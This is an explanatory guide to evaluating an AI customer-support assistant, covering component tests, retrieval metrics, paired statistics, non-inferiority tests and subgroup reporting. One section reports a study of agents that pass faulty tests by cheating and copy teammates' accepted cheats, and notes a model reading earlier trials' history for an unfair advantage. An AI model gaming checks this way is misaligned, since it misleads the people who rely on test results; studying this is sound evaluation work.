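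Preparing correct inputs takes staff time. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a method that needs no answer key and try it on a camera system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds signs, signals and obstacles, then passes some of them to one of five classifiers, for example to read the limit on a speed sign. They ran each image through the system as recorded and again with artificial fog, snow, blur or other corruption. A classifier had to give the same label both times. The detector had to report no new objects, keep its labels, and place its boxes in almost exactly the same positions. If any component broke its rules, the run counted as a system failure. Each component's score reflected how often it broke its rules in failed runs.

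The detector had the highest score under all ten reported corruptions. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. It is therefore sensible to investigate the detector first, but these scores aren't strong evidence that it is at fault. They are correlations, as Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge, and three of the five classifiers never ran. The scores are meant to be shares of a total, yet they add up to as little as 0.10 for one corruption and to 1.05 for another.

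A consistent system can also be wrong. The detector's rules, as written, would pass a detector that missed everything in fog, because it would report no new objects. The retailer could still use the idea with little effort by adding typos to old tickets and checking whether the category and the retrieved passages stay the same. It would then supply correct inputs to confirm whether a suspected part is at fault.

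### Does a better retriever mean better answers?

The retailer has found that retrieval errors cause the most failed tickets, and it wants to compare ten retrievers without running the whole assistant ten times. That works only if a retriever's own score predicts the quality of the final answers. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for retrieval than for most other components, and their results seem to conflict at first.

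Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used five public datasets of questions, factual claims and conversations. For each input, a retriever found 50 short passages from Wikipedia, and a small language model answered from them. They scored the retrieved passages with several kinds of relevance label and compared those scores with the quality of the answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of input pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.2 means that the scores agree on the order of about 60% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

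With the datasets' standard relevance labels, tau was between 0.01 and 0.22. It was no better, between −0.04 and 0.19, when another language model judged whether each passage was relevant. Salemi and Zamani's alternative, eRAG, gives each passage by itself to the model that will write the answers and labels the passage by the quality of the resulting answer. With those labels, tau rose to between 0.30 and 0.64.

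eRAG has an obvious advantage in this contest, since its labels come from the same model and the same answer key as the final score. They also have to be made again when the model changes, and a passage that helps only in combination with another gets no credit. The answering model was tiny by current standards, with 60 million parameters, though one almost four times larger gave similar results.

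Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, reached a more encouraging conclusion with labels of a different kind. Human assessors had listed the facts a complete answer must contain. A retriever earned credit for documents containing those facts, with less credit for repeating a fact or placing it far down the list. The researchers combined 15 retrieval set-ups with four ways of writing answers and measured what share of the required facts appeared in each answer with a proper citation. In the harder of two text collections, the system had to write reports from news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. These are the correlations there, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none:

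| How the system searches | Individual requests: required facts | Individual requests: relevance | Averages per retriever: required facts | Averages per retriever: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Repeatedly, to fill gaps | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The table largely reconciles the two studies. Salemi and Zamani asked whether the questions with better search results got better answers. Samuel and colleagues also found that ordinary relevance predicted almost nothing on individual requests. But when they averaged each retriever's results over all 19 requests, relevance predicted as well as required facts did in the system that searches once. Requests differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the retriever, and averaging over the same requests for every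 retriever probably removes much of that noise. Relevance scores can therefore help in choosing a retriever even when they barely predict which tickets will fail.

How well a retrieval score predicts answer quality also depends on the relevance labels. Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a relevant Wikipedia article as relevant, including passages unrelated to the question. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested similarly loose labels on 96 questions about a telecoms company's business documents. A score that gave credit for finding the right document had a correlation of only 0.05 with human ratings of the answers, compared with 0.35 for a score that counted how many of the necessary words had been retrieved.

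Brabant also warns against trusting a high correlation from a single system. A score that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with answer quality, because easy questions get better answers, but it would rate every retriever the same. This may be why one of the automatic retrieval scores in the study reached a correlation of almost 0.7. Comparing at least two systems on the same questions guards against this.

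Samuel and colleagues' averages have the opposite weakness, because each correlation rests on only 15 retrieval set-ups. By the usual formula, the correlation of 0.81 for the simplest system could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.93, and the 0.29 for repeated searching anywhere from −0.26 to 0.70. A lower correlation in more complex systems still makes sense, because a system that searches again can make up for a poor retriever. With the weakest retriever, the system that searched repeatedly covered 49% of the required facts and the one that searched once covered 45%. With the retriever that worked best for the single search, the repeated search covered 55% and the single search 61%. The extra searching made the answers depend less on the retriever but did not make them better overall.

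Better retrieval scores can even accompany less complete output. When the same researchers tested articles written from videos of news events, better retrieval went with more accurate statements but slightly fewer of the required facts. They suspect the model's training data already covered the events, so the model used the videos mainly to check what it had learned. This shouldn't happen with a retailer's private returns policy, but it might with the standard rules of consumer law.

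For the kettle ticket, staff could mark the facts the assistant needs, such as the policy's coverage of damage on arrival and the deadline for reporting it. The retailer can compare retrievers by their average score for finding such facts, then run the best two or three through the whole workflow. Commey suggests starting with a target of finding about 80% of the necessary passages among the top five results, but stresses that the right figure depends on the product. If each ticket needed one passage and no later step made up for a miss, the assistant could succeed on at most 80% of tickets at that target, so the retailer needs to aim much higher.

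### Grading the steps or the result

The assistant described so far runs its steps in a fixed order. An agent that chooses its own tools can take different steps on every trial, and developers disagree about whether a test should examine those steps.

Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced. It found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers hadn't thought of. On a flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, so evaluators who grade results still have to decide which ones are acceptable.

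Mullen and Gunderman argue for checking an agent's steps with small tests of single actions, such as whether a coding agent asks a question when a request is vague, or runs the validator after changing a build file. In one example, a user asks for the weather in Mountain View, California, and the agent passes only if it searches the web. An agent that always guessed "sunny" would often be right, so a test of the answer alone would often pass it. Small tests of this kind are fast enough to run after every edit, and a failure points to the behaviour that changed.

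The two positions are close in practice. Mullen and Gunderman advise against requiring a rigid sequence of steps for complex tasks and suggest judging whether the agent solved the problem safely. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund checks both that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through. Neither explains how to tell a necessary step from one that only reflects the test designer's habits.

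To decide whether a test should require a step, the retailer can ask whether it would object to a correct result reached without that step. If the assistant refunds the right person without checking who they are, it got the right result by luck and will eventually refund the wrong person, so the test should require the identity check. But nobody would object if the assistant read the order record before the policy. The test can state a condition, such as "no refund before a successful identity check", and leave the rest of the route open. Gorinova and colleagues think the central unsolved problem in evaluating coding agents is how to specify what a system must do without prescribing how it does it.

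### When agents see one another's work

An agent can behave well alone but badly in a team of agents that read and build on each other's output, and more companies now use such teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

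When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file listing their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

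Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance implies that cheating is allowed and because it gives them working code. The need for working code fits the copying of rejected cheats, since every honest solution in the file had failed too.

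A single sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. When the instructions for lone agents said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty file cheated. A component test that leaves out part of the real instructions could therefore miss the problem.

In some conditions, cheating carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agents cheated on the second problem.

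Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these rates don't carry over to customer service, but the recommendation to let agents see the graded work of others during evaluations still applies. If the retailer's agents share a log of closed tickets, the team could insert one that an agent closed as "resolved" without answering the customer, then count how many agents start doing the same. The team should restore the log after each trial, because leftover records can affect later results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

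### Dividing the effort

The retailer should fund the end-to-end test first, because the release criteria concern what customers get and component scores cannot replace that test. The budget should cover enough whole tickets, and enough human grading, to check those criteria on the final version. Gorinova and colleagues answer the objection that component tests cost too much by noting that even one component score alongside the overall result is useful. The retailer should choose retrieval for that score, because supplying correct inputs there fixed the most failed tickets.

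After that, a part deserves its own test if it has caused failures before, or if its failures are too rare or too damaging to wait for them to appear in tests of whole tickets. A random sample of tickets contains few large refunds, but a program can send thousands of invented amounts through the payment step overnight, including many just below and just above the approval limit. The team can run these tests after every change and the full workflow on each serious candidate for release. If a new retriever scores five points higher on its own test but version B resolves no more tickets, the team has no reason to switch to it unless it is faster or cheaper.

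## How certain a measured difference is

The invented retailer's team runs both versions once on the same 1,000 tickets, a random sample of last month's traffic. Version A passes 886 and version B passes 900, so B is ahead by 1.4 percentage points. A rerun or a different sample of 1,000 tickets would give a slightly different gap, so the team has to work out how much of the 1.4 points could be luck.

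How certain a measured difference is depends on what it is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two measures in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact cases in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar cases that could have been in the test. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary from run to run. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which cases were drawn, so it needs a wider interval.

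*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each model gives the same answers every time it is run, so the second certainly did better on those questions. But a model that can answer half of all such questions correctly will typically score about 5 points above or below 50 on a random set of 100, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model would do better on another set.

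Sometimes only the exact cases matter, as with a targeted set of past failures or Wang's example of driving tests whose questions are published in advance. But the retailer needs generalized accuracy, because version B will answer next month's tickets. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

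### Comparing the versions ticket by ticket

Because both versions answered the same tickets, the team can count where they differed:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 840 | 46 |
| A fails | 60 | 54 |

The versions agree on 894 tickets, which favour neither. Only the other 106 bear on which version is better, a point that Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, trace to the statistician Quinn McNemar's work in 1947. The standard error of the gain is:

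SE = √( 60 + 46 − (60 − 46)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000 = 0.0103, or 1.03 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, from about −0.6 to +3.4 points. If the team repeated the evaluation many times with new tickets, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

A team that looked only at the two totals would have to treat the runs as unrelated:

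SE = √( 0.886 × 0.114 / 1,000 + 0.900 × 0.100 / 1,000 ) = 0.0138, or 1.38 points

This formula allows for the chance that one version got easier tickets, which can't have happened here. Without pairing, the team would need about 1,800 tickets per version to match the precision it already has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free", since it takes no extra runs.

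The team's best estimate is a gain of 1.4 points, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than three points. The team therefore can't conclude that B is better or that the two versions are equally good. B misses the retailer's primary criterion because its measured gain is not larger than the margin of error. The interval doesn't account for any errors by a model judge, which need the separate correction described earlier.

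The uncertainty is smaller when only these exact tickets are considered. Suppose rerunning either version changes its verdict on 4.5% of the tickets. Run-to-run variation then accounts for 0.045 of the total variance of 0.106 in the differences, and the standard error is √(0.045 / 1,000), or 0.67 points. The interval for the difference runs from +0.1 to +2.7 points. The team has fairly good evidence that B is better on last month's 1,000 tickets, but not that it will be better on next month's.

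A test this size was unlikely to show whether the gain was real. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if that gain was at least about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.9 points here. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports this threshold, called the minimum detectable effect, for its own tests. By Miller's formula, the team would need about 4,200 tickets for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.4 points. It could have calculated this number in advance, because the main input is how often the versions disagree, which a pilot can estimate.

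### Several tickets from one customer

So far, each ticket has counted as a separate piece of evidence. That would be wrong if the team had picked 250 customers and taken four tickets from each. If version B mishandles one customer's unusual account, it may fail all four tickets for the same reason.

The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance that lies between customers instead of between one customer's tickets. With m tickets per customer, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

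design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the 1,000 tickets carry as much information as about 1,000 / 1.9 = 526 independent ones. The standard error of the gain rises from 1.03 to 1.42 points, and the interval widens to −1.4 to +4.2 points. If ρ were 1, all of a customer's tickets together would count as one.

To compare versions, the team has to calculate ρ from the differences between B and A on each ticket, not from either version's pass rate. Customers whose messages both versions fail on make the pass rates more clustered but have little effect on the differences. Miller's method gives the standard error without estimating ρ. The team subtracts the average gain from each ticket's difference, adds up the results for each customer and squares each customer's total. It then adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number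 of tickets.

Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, each rule produced about 45 questions, and the correlation between questions from the same rule (ρ) was about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore gave about as much information as 130 independent questions, and accounting for clustering raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

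The retailer can mostly avoid the problem by sampling tickets at random from the full 100,000. Even if every customer sent four tickets a month, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 15 pairs from the same customer. Translating 300 English tickets into Spanish and Portuguese, by contrast, would produce 900 cases but only 300 separate situations.

### More trials or more tickets

Repeated trials of one ticket are also a cluster. Five trials on each of 1,000 tickets aren't 5,000 independent results, so the team should average each version's trials on a ticket before comparing the versions. With n tickets and K trials of each version per ticket:

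SE = √( (variance between tickets + variance within tickets / K) / n )

Here the variance between tickets describes how B's true advantage differs from one ticket to another, and the variance within tickets comes from reruns. Extra trials reduce only the second. In the retailer's example the two parts are 0.061 and 0.045, which gives:

| Tickets | Trials of each version per ticket | Total runs per version | SE of the gain, in points |
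|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.46 |

For the same number of runs, adding new tickets always reduces the standard error at least as much as repeating trials on the same tickets. More trials on these 1,000 tickets could never bring the standard error below 0.78.

But new tickets often cost more, because somebody has to check the order record and write the rule for judging the result. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of trials:

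K = √( (cost of preparing a ticket / cost of one more trial) × (variance within / variance between) )

If preparing a ticket costs €2.50 in staff time and running and grading both versions once costs €0.20, about three trials per ticket is best. If a person has to grade every reply, a trial may cost almost as much as a new ticket, and one trial per ticket is usually best.

Repeated trials help more when the versions are similar, because similar versions tend to do poorly on the same cases and the remaining differences come mostly from reruns. Wang found this pattern in most of the language model comparisons studied, chiefly on mathematics and coding. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing or repeated trials. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and pairing with averaged trials reduced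 it to between 2 and 4. A retailer that has changed one line of a prompt may see a similar benefit, but it should measure the rerun variation on its own tickets.

Having one model grade the same answer repeatedly can add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

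Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, to reduce noise. The team would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one it plans to release. Lowering the temperature also may not make the average score more precise. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, because questions the model used to answer correctly 60% of the time are now always answered correctly, and those it used to answer correctly 40% of the time are now always answered incorrectly.

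### One success or three in a row

Repeated trials can also show how consistent the assistant is, and Anthropic describes two measures of this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits a coding tool that can write several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k trials succeed. It suits products that users expect to work every time.

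An assistant that resolves a ticket in 75% of trials has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%, and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. But these figures apply to a whole test set only if every ticket has the same 75% chance. Three invented sets with the same average show how much this matters:

| Chance of success per trial | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every ticket | 75% | 98% | 42% |
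| 100% on half the tickets, 50% on the others | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| 100% on three quarters, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The team therefore has to estimate pass^3 for each ticket and average the results. If four of a ticket's five trials succeed, cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. A better method is to calculate the share of possible three-trial groups that contain only successes. Here, four of the ten groups do, so the estimate is 40%. Researchers at Princeton University also use five runs per task to measure consistency.

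For the retailer, pass@3 would be misleading because it counts a ticket as resolved if any of three attempts succeeds, while a customer receives only one reply. The ordinary pass rate estimates the share of tickets the assistant will resolve. Comparing it with pass^3 helps the team find tickets that fail only sometimes, which a single run can easily miss.

### What mixed models add

Averages become awkward when the data contain several versions, repeated trials and customers with different numbers of tickets. AI 800-3 proposes a generalized linear mixed model, which analyses all the results together. For the retailer, it might take this form:

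log-odds of passing = effect of the version + effect of the ticket + effect of the customer

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. The model estimates a separate effect for each version, but treats the effects of tickets and customers as random draws from wider populations, usually with a bell-shaped distribution.

According to NIST's summary, such statistical models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but with narrower intervals. They also separate variation between questions from variation within each question. Of two reasoning tasks on which AI models averaged about 83%, one had more consistent results within each question but larger differences in score between questions. The estimated difficulty of each question can also help a team find faulty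 cases.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The common version of the statistical model assumes that any two tickets from one customer are equally similar, and that the degree of similarity is the same for every customer. This will be inaccurate if some customers send near-copies and others send unrelated requests. Leaving out a term can also make the estimate less precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two systems when the model included each question's subject but not the question itself. Adding the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple pairing.

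For two versions and one trial per ticket, the paired formula is enough. A mixed model is more useful when the team compares several versions, but the team still has to adjust for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the usual 5% threshold. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. Dividing the threshold by six, the number of pairs, reduced that rate to 4%.

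### No difference found, or no worse than agreed

Suppose version B costs less than A, and the retailer would accept B if its quality were the same. The team might test 100 tickets, find no significant difference and release B, but a test that small would probably miss a loss of several points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes the same objection to claims that a compressed model, which needs less computing power, is as good as the original. Singh audited 16 published claims and found none where the largest acceptable difference had been stated in advance.

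A non-inferiority test starts with that limit. The retailer decides before testing that it could accept a loss of, say, 2 points, and B passes if the whole 95% interval lies above −2. The following invented results show why this differs from looking for a significant difference:

| Interval for B minus A, in points | Significant difference? | Loss of 2 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to +3.4 (the 1,000 tickets) | No | Yes |
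| −5.0 to +7.8 (same rates, 100 tickets) | No | No |
| −1.5 to −0.3 (a much larger test) | Yes, B is worse | Yes |

The last row is consistent, because B can be measurably worse and still good enough. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which was within the agreed margin of 10.

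To plan a non-inferiority test, the team needs the share of tickets on which the versions disagree, d, and the margin, m. If the versions are truly equal, the number of tickets required is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / m²

With 1.96 in the formula, a version whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of being approved, and with 0.84, a version as good as the current one has an 80% chance. With 10.6% disagreement and a 2-point margin, the retailer needs about 2,080 tickets. If it accepts a 5% risk of wrong approval, 1.64 replaces 1.96 and the number falls to about 1,640. At the 2.5% risk, it needs about 925 tickets for a 3-point margin and about 8,320 for a 1-point margin.

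B's 1,000 tickets were enough to rule out a 2-point loss only because B happened to score higher than A. If B were truly 1 point worse than A, it would be 1 point from the limit, and the team would again need more than 8,000 tickets for an 80% chance of approval.

Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, which also require that B isn't better by more than the margin. The formula gives too few cases for these tests, so the chance of success is 60% instead of the nominal 80%, because the result has to stay within both limits. The one-sided test is right for the retailer, who would be happy to see B do better.

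The disagreement rate matters more here than how hard the tickets are. Across 1,707 comparisons of original and compressed models, Singh found that the typical share of results that changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the two models got different questions right. A retailer that sees no change in the total should still read the tickets that B newly fails.

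### Fewer than a few hundred cases

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. This approximation works well for 1,000 tickets but poorly for a pilot of 30. If version B passes 27 of 30, the usual formula gives an interval from 79% to 101%. If it passes all 30, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that version B can never fail.

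Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single pass rate they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for k passes in n cases, with z = 1.96, is:

( k + z²/2 ± z × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

For 27 passes out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate is 74% to 97%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for samples of 15 to 100.

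The two papers disagree about how to compare versions on the same small set of tickets. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. In Arawjo's later simulations, a simpler method by Bonett and Price had better coverage in the worst cases and produced fewer false positives. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary ticket to each kind of disagreement, then applies the ordinary paired formula. Suppose B alone passes 4 of 30 tickets and A alone passes none. The ordinary paired interval runs from +1 to +25 points, which suggests a gain, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −2 to +27 and includes zero. The Bonett–Price method is a reasonable default, but it assumes that tickets are independent, so it doesn't handle several tickets from one customer.

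Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases. This popular method repeatedly resamples the team's own results to see how much the average varies, but most versions of it gave intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

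## Reporting results by user group and type of data

The invented retailer's version B passed 900 of 1,000 tickets and version A passed 886, a gain small enough to be luck. Dividing the same tickets by language changes the picture:

| Language | Tickets | A passes | B passes | Only B passes | Only A passes | Exact paired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 720 (90%) | 744 (93%) | 50 | 26 | 0.008 |
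| Spanish | 150 | 126 (84%) | 126 (84%) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 2 | 12 | 0.013 |
| All | 1,000 | 886 (88.6%) | 900 (90%) | 60 | 46 | 0.21 |

The p-values depend only on the tickets that one version resolved and the other did not. There are 14 of these in Portuguese, of which version A resolved 12 and version B resolved 2. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 1.3% of the time. The Portuguese loss is therefore better established than the overall gain, even though it is based on a twentieth of the tickets. At these rates, version B would resolve 2,400 more English tickets a month than version A and 1,000 fewer Portuguese ones.

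The team can be much surer that the pass rate in Portuguese fell from A to B than of B's exact rate. B passed 30 of 50 tickets, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 46% to 72%, and A passed 40, which gives 67% to 89%. These intervals overlap, but they don't account for both versions having answered the same 50 tickets. The Bonett–Price method uses that pairing and estimates that the pass rate fell by between 5 and 33 percentage points. Both methods treat the tickets as independent, so the team should check whether the 12 tickets that A passed and B failed came from only two or three customers.

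### Choosing slices before seeing the results

The retailer had named language in its release criteria. If somebody had instead noticed the Portuguese failures while browsing the results, the same p-value would be weaker evidence, because there are thousands of ways to divide 1,000 tickets into groups and some groups will look bad by chance. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an evaluation confirmatory if it tests hypotheses stated in advance and accounts for other factors that could affect performance. Exploratory evaluations have more freedom but can't provide conclusive evidence. The paper classifies most well-known studies of group differences in AI systems as exploratory.

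A slice is worth naming in advance if a bad result in it would change what the team does. The invented retailer might choose these:

| Type | Slices | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| User group | Customers over 70 | The customer, if asked and willing |
| Language | English, Spanish, Portuguese | A person who reads the ticket |
| Task | Refunds, deliveries, tickets with two orders | The answer key for the case |
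| Input quality | Typos, photographs, missing order numbers | A program |
| Severity | Refunds that need staff approval | The order record |
| Intersection | Portuguese refund tickets | The labels above, combined |

A person should label the language of each ticket because the assistant's own language detector may cause some of the errors. If it mistakes some Portuguese tickets for Spanish and the team slices by its output, the worst-handled tickets will be missing from the Portuguese slice. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example from face recognition, where a test that uses only photographs in which the software has found a face will miss everyone whose face it can't find.

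Intersections matter because a problem can be worse for people who belong to two groups than for either group as a whole. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. But dividing the cases this way quickly leaves too few in each intersection. Three languages, six tasks and three levels of input quality make 54 combinations, and the 18 Portuguese ones would have fewer than three tickets each, so the retailer has to pick the few combinations it cares about most.

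The choice of slices also affects how a team explains a gap. NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than photographs of Black or white people, but noted that the groups also differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs. Version A's lower pass rate in Portuguese than in English may mean that Portuguese customers send harder tickets. Harder tickets can't explain the fall from A to B, since both versions answered the same ones. If 10 of the 12 lost tickets were refunds, the fault might lie in how B handles Portuguese refunds, and the team would need to test more Portuguese refund tickets to find out.

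Barocas and colleagues warn that testing everyone under the same conditions, which could avoid such complications, can hide a disparity. Tests that use only well-lit photographs, for example, would not show that poor lighting reduces the accuracy of face detection more for people with darker skin. A retailer that corrected the typos in its test tickets might likewise hide a weakness that mainly affects people writing in a second language.

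The same gap can look small or large depending on how a team states it. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the absolute difference is 9 percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be rejected. NIST prefers error rates to success rates for face recognition because readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. In the retailer's table, the Portuguese pass rate fell by a quarter, while the number of Portuguese customers with a badly handled ticket doubled.

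### What group labels cost the people they describe

The retailer can tell a ticket's language by reading it, but it doesn't know the customer's age, ethnicity or disabilities. It could guess these from names or writing style, but Barocas and colleagues object that such guesses are often wrong and impose labels on people, and that treating a visible trait as the mark of a group can stigmatise the group's members. A dataset that records group membership can also harm people if someone misuses it, and some people may not want the evaluation done at all, even if it would do good.

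Asking people directly gives better labels and lets the team get their consent and pay them. It also adds to the burden on already disadvantaged groups, who have to supply the data that shows how badly a system treats them. The invented retailer could invite customers to join a paid test panel and keep their answers separate from its order records. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because a result for six customers may be enough to identify them.

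A team that doesn't need results for a particular group can slice by something it can observe instead. Results for messages with many spelling mistakes would show some of the problems that dyslexic customers face, without anyone having to record who is dyslexic. They wouldn't show how well the assistant serves dyslexic customers as a group, because many dyslexic customers write without mistakes and many other people make them.

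### Slices with few cases

The best remedy for a small slice is to add more cases. The stratified sample described earlier would have had 300 Portuguese tickets instead of 50. At the total cost of €2.70 per ticket assumed earlier, the extra 250 would cost €675.

Merging small slices is easy but can hide a failure. If the retailer combined Spanish and Portuguese as "other languages", version A would pass 166 of 200 tickets and B would pass 156. The 20-point fall in Portuguese would become a 5-point fall in the merged slice, with a p-value of about 0.10.

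Statisticians have a third option, called shrinkage, which moves each slice's result towards the average of all the slices. The fewer cases a slice has, the further its result moves. In a common version known as empirical Bayes:

estimate = μ + w × (slice's own pass rate − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here μ is the average pass rate across slices, τ is how much the true rates typically differ from that average, σ² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of cases in the slice. Suppose μ is 90%, τ is 5 points and σ² is 0.09. A slice that passed 60% of its cases would have an estimated pass rate of 83% with 10 cases, 73% with 50, and 63% with 300.

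Shrinkage introduces a bias, because it pulls estimates towards the average even for slices where the model really does perform badly. But it removes so much random error that the estimates are usually closer to the truth overall. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested shrinkage on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the model's true performance for every group. They then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 admissions and tried to recover those true values from each.

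Combining four categories of race, four of age and two of gender gave 32 groups. In a sample of 5,000, nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 members and a quarter had fewer than 10. One sample included 2,689 female patients, of whom 620 were over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic.

The method they propose, structured regression, lets a small group borrow information from groups that resemble it. Those six women share their gender with some groups, their age with others and their ethnicity with others again. The method predicts each group's result from these characteristics, from a separate term for each of the 32 groups, and from medical facts such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. It chooses the weights θ that minimise:

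Σ (1/σ²ₐ) × (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ × Σ |θⱼ|

Zₐ is the raw result for group a, φₐ is the list of its characteristics, and σ²ₐ is the variance of its raw result, so large groups count for more. The last term penalises large weights. If λ is zero, the method returns the raw results, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers chose λ by checking which value best predicted held-out data.

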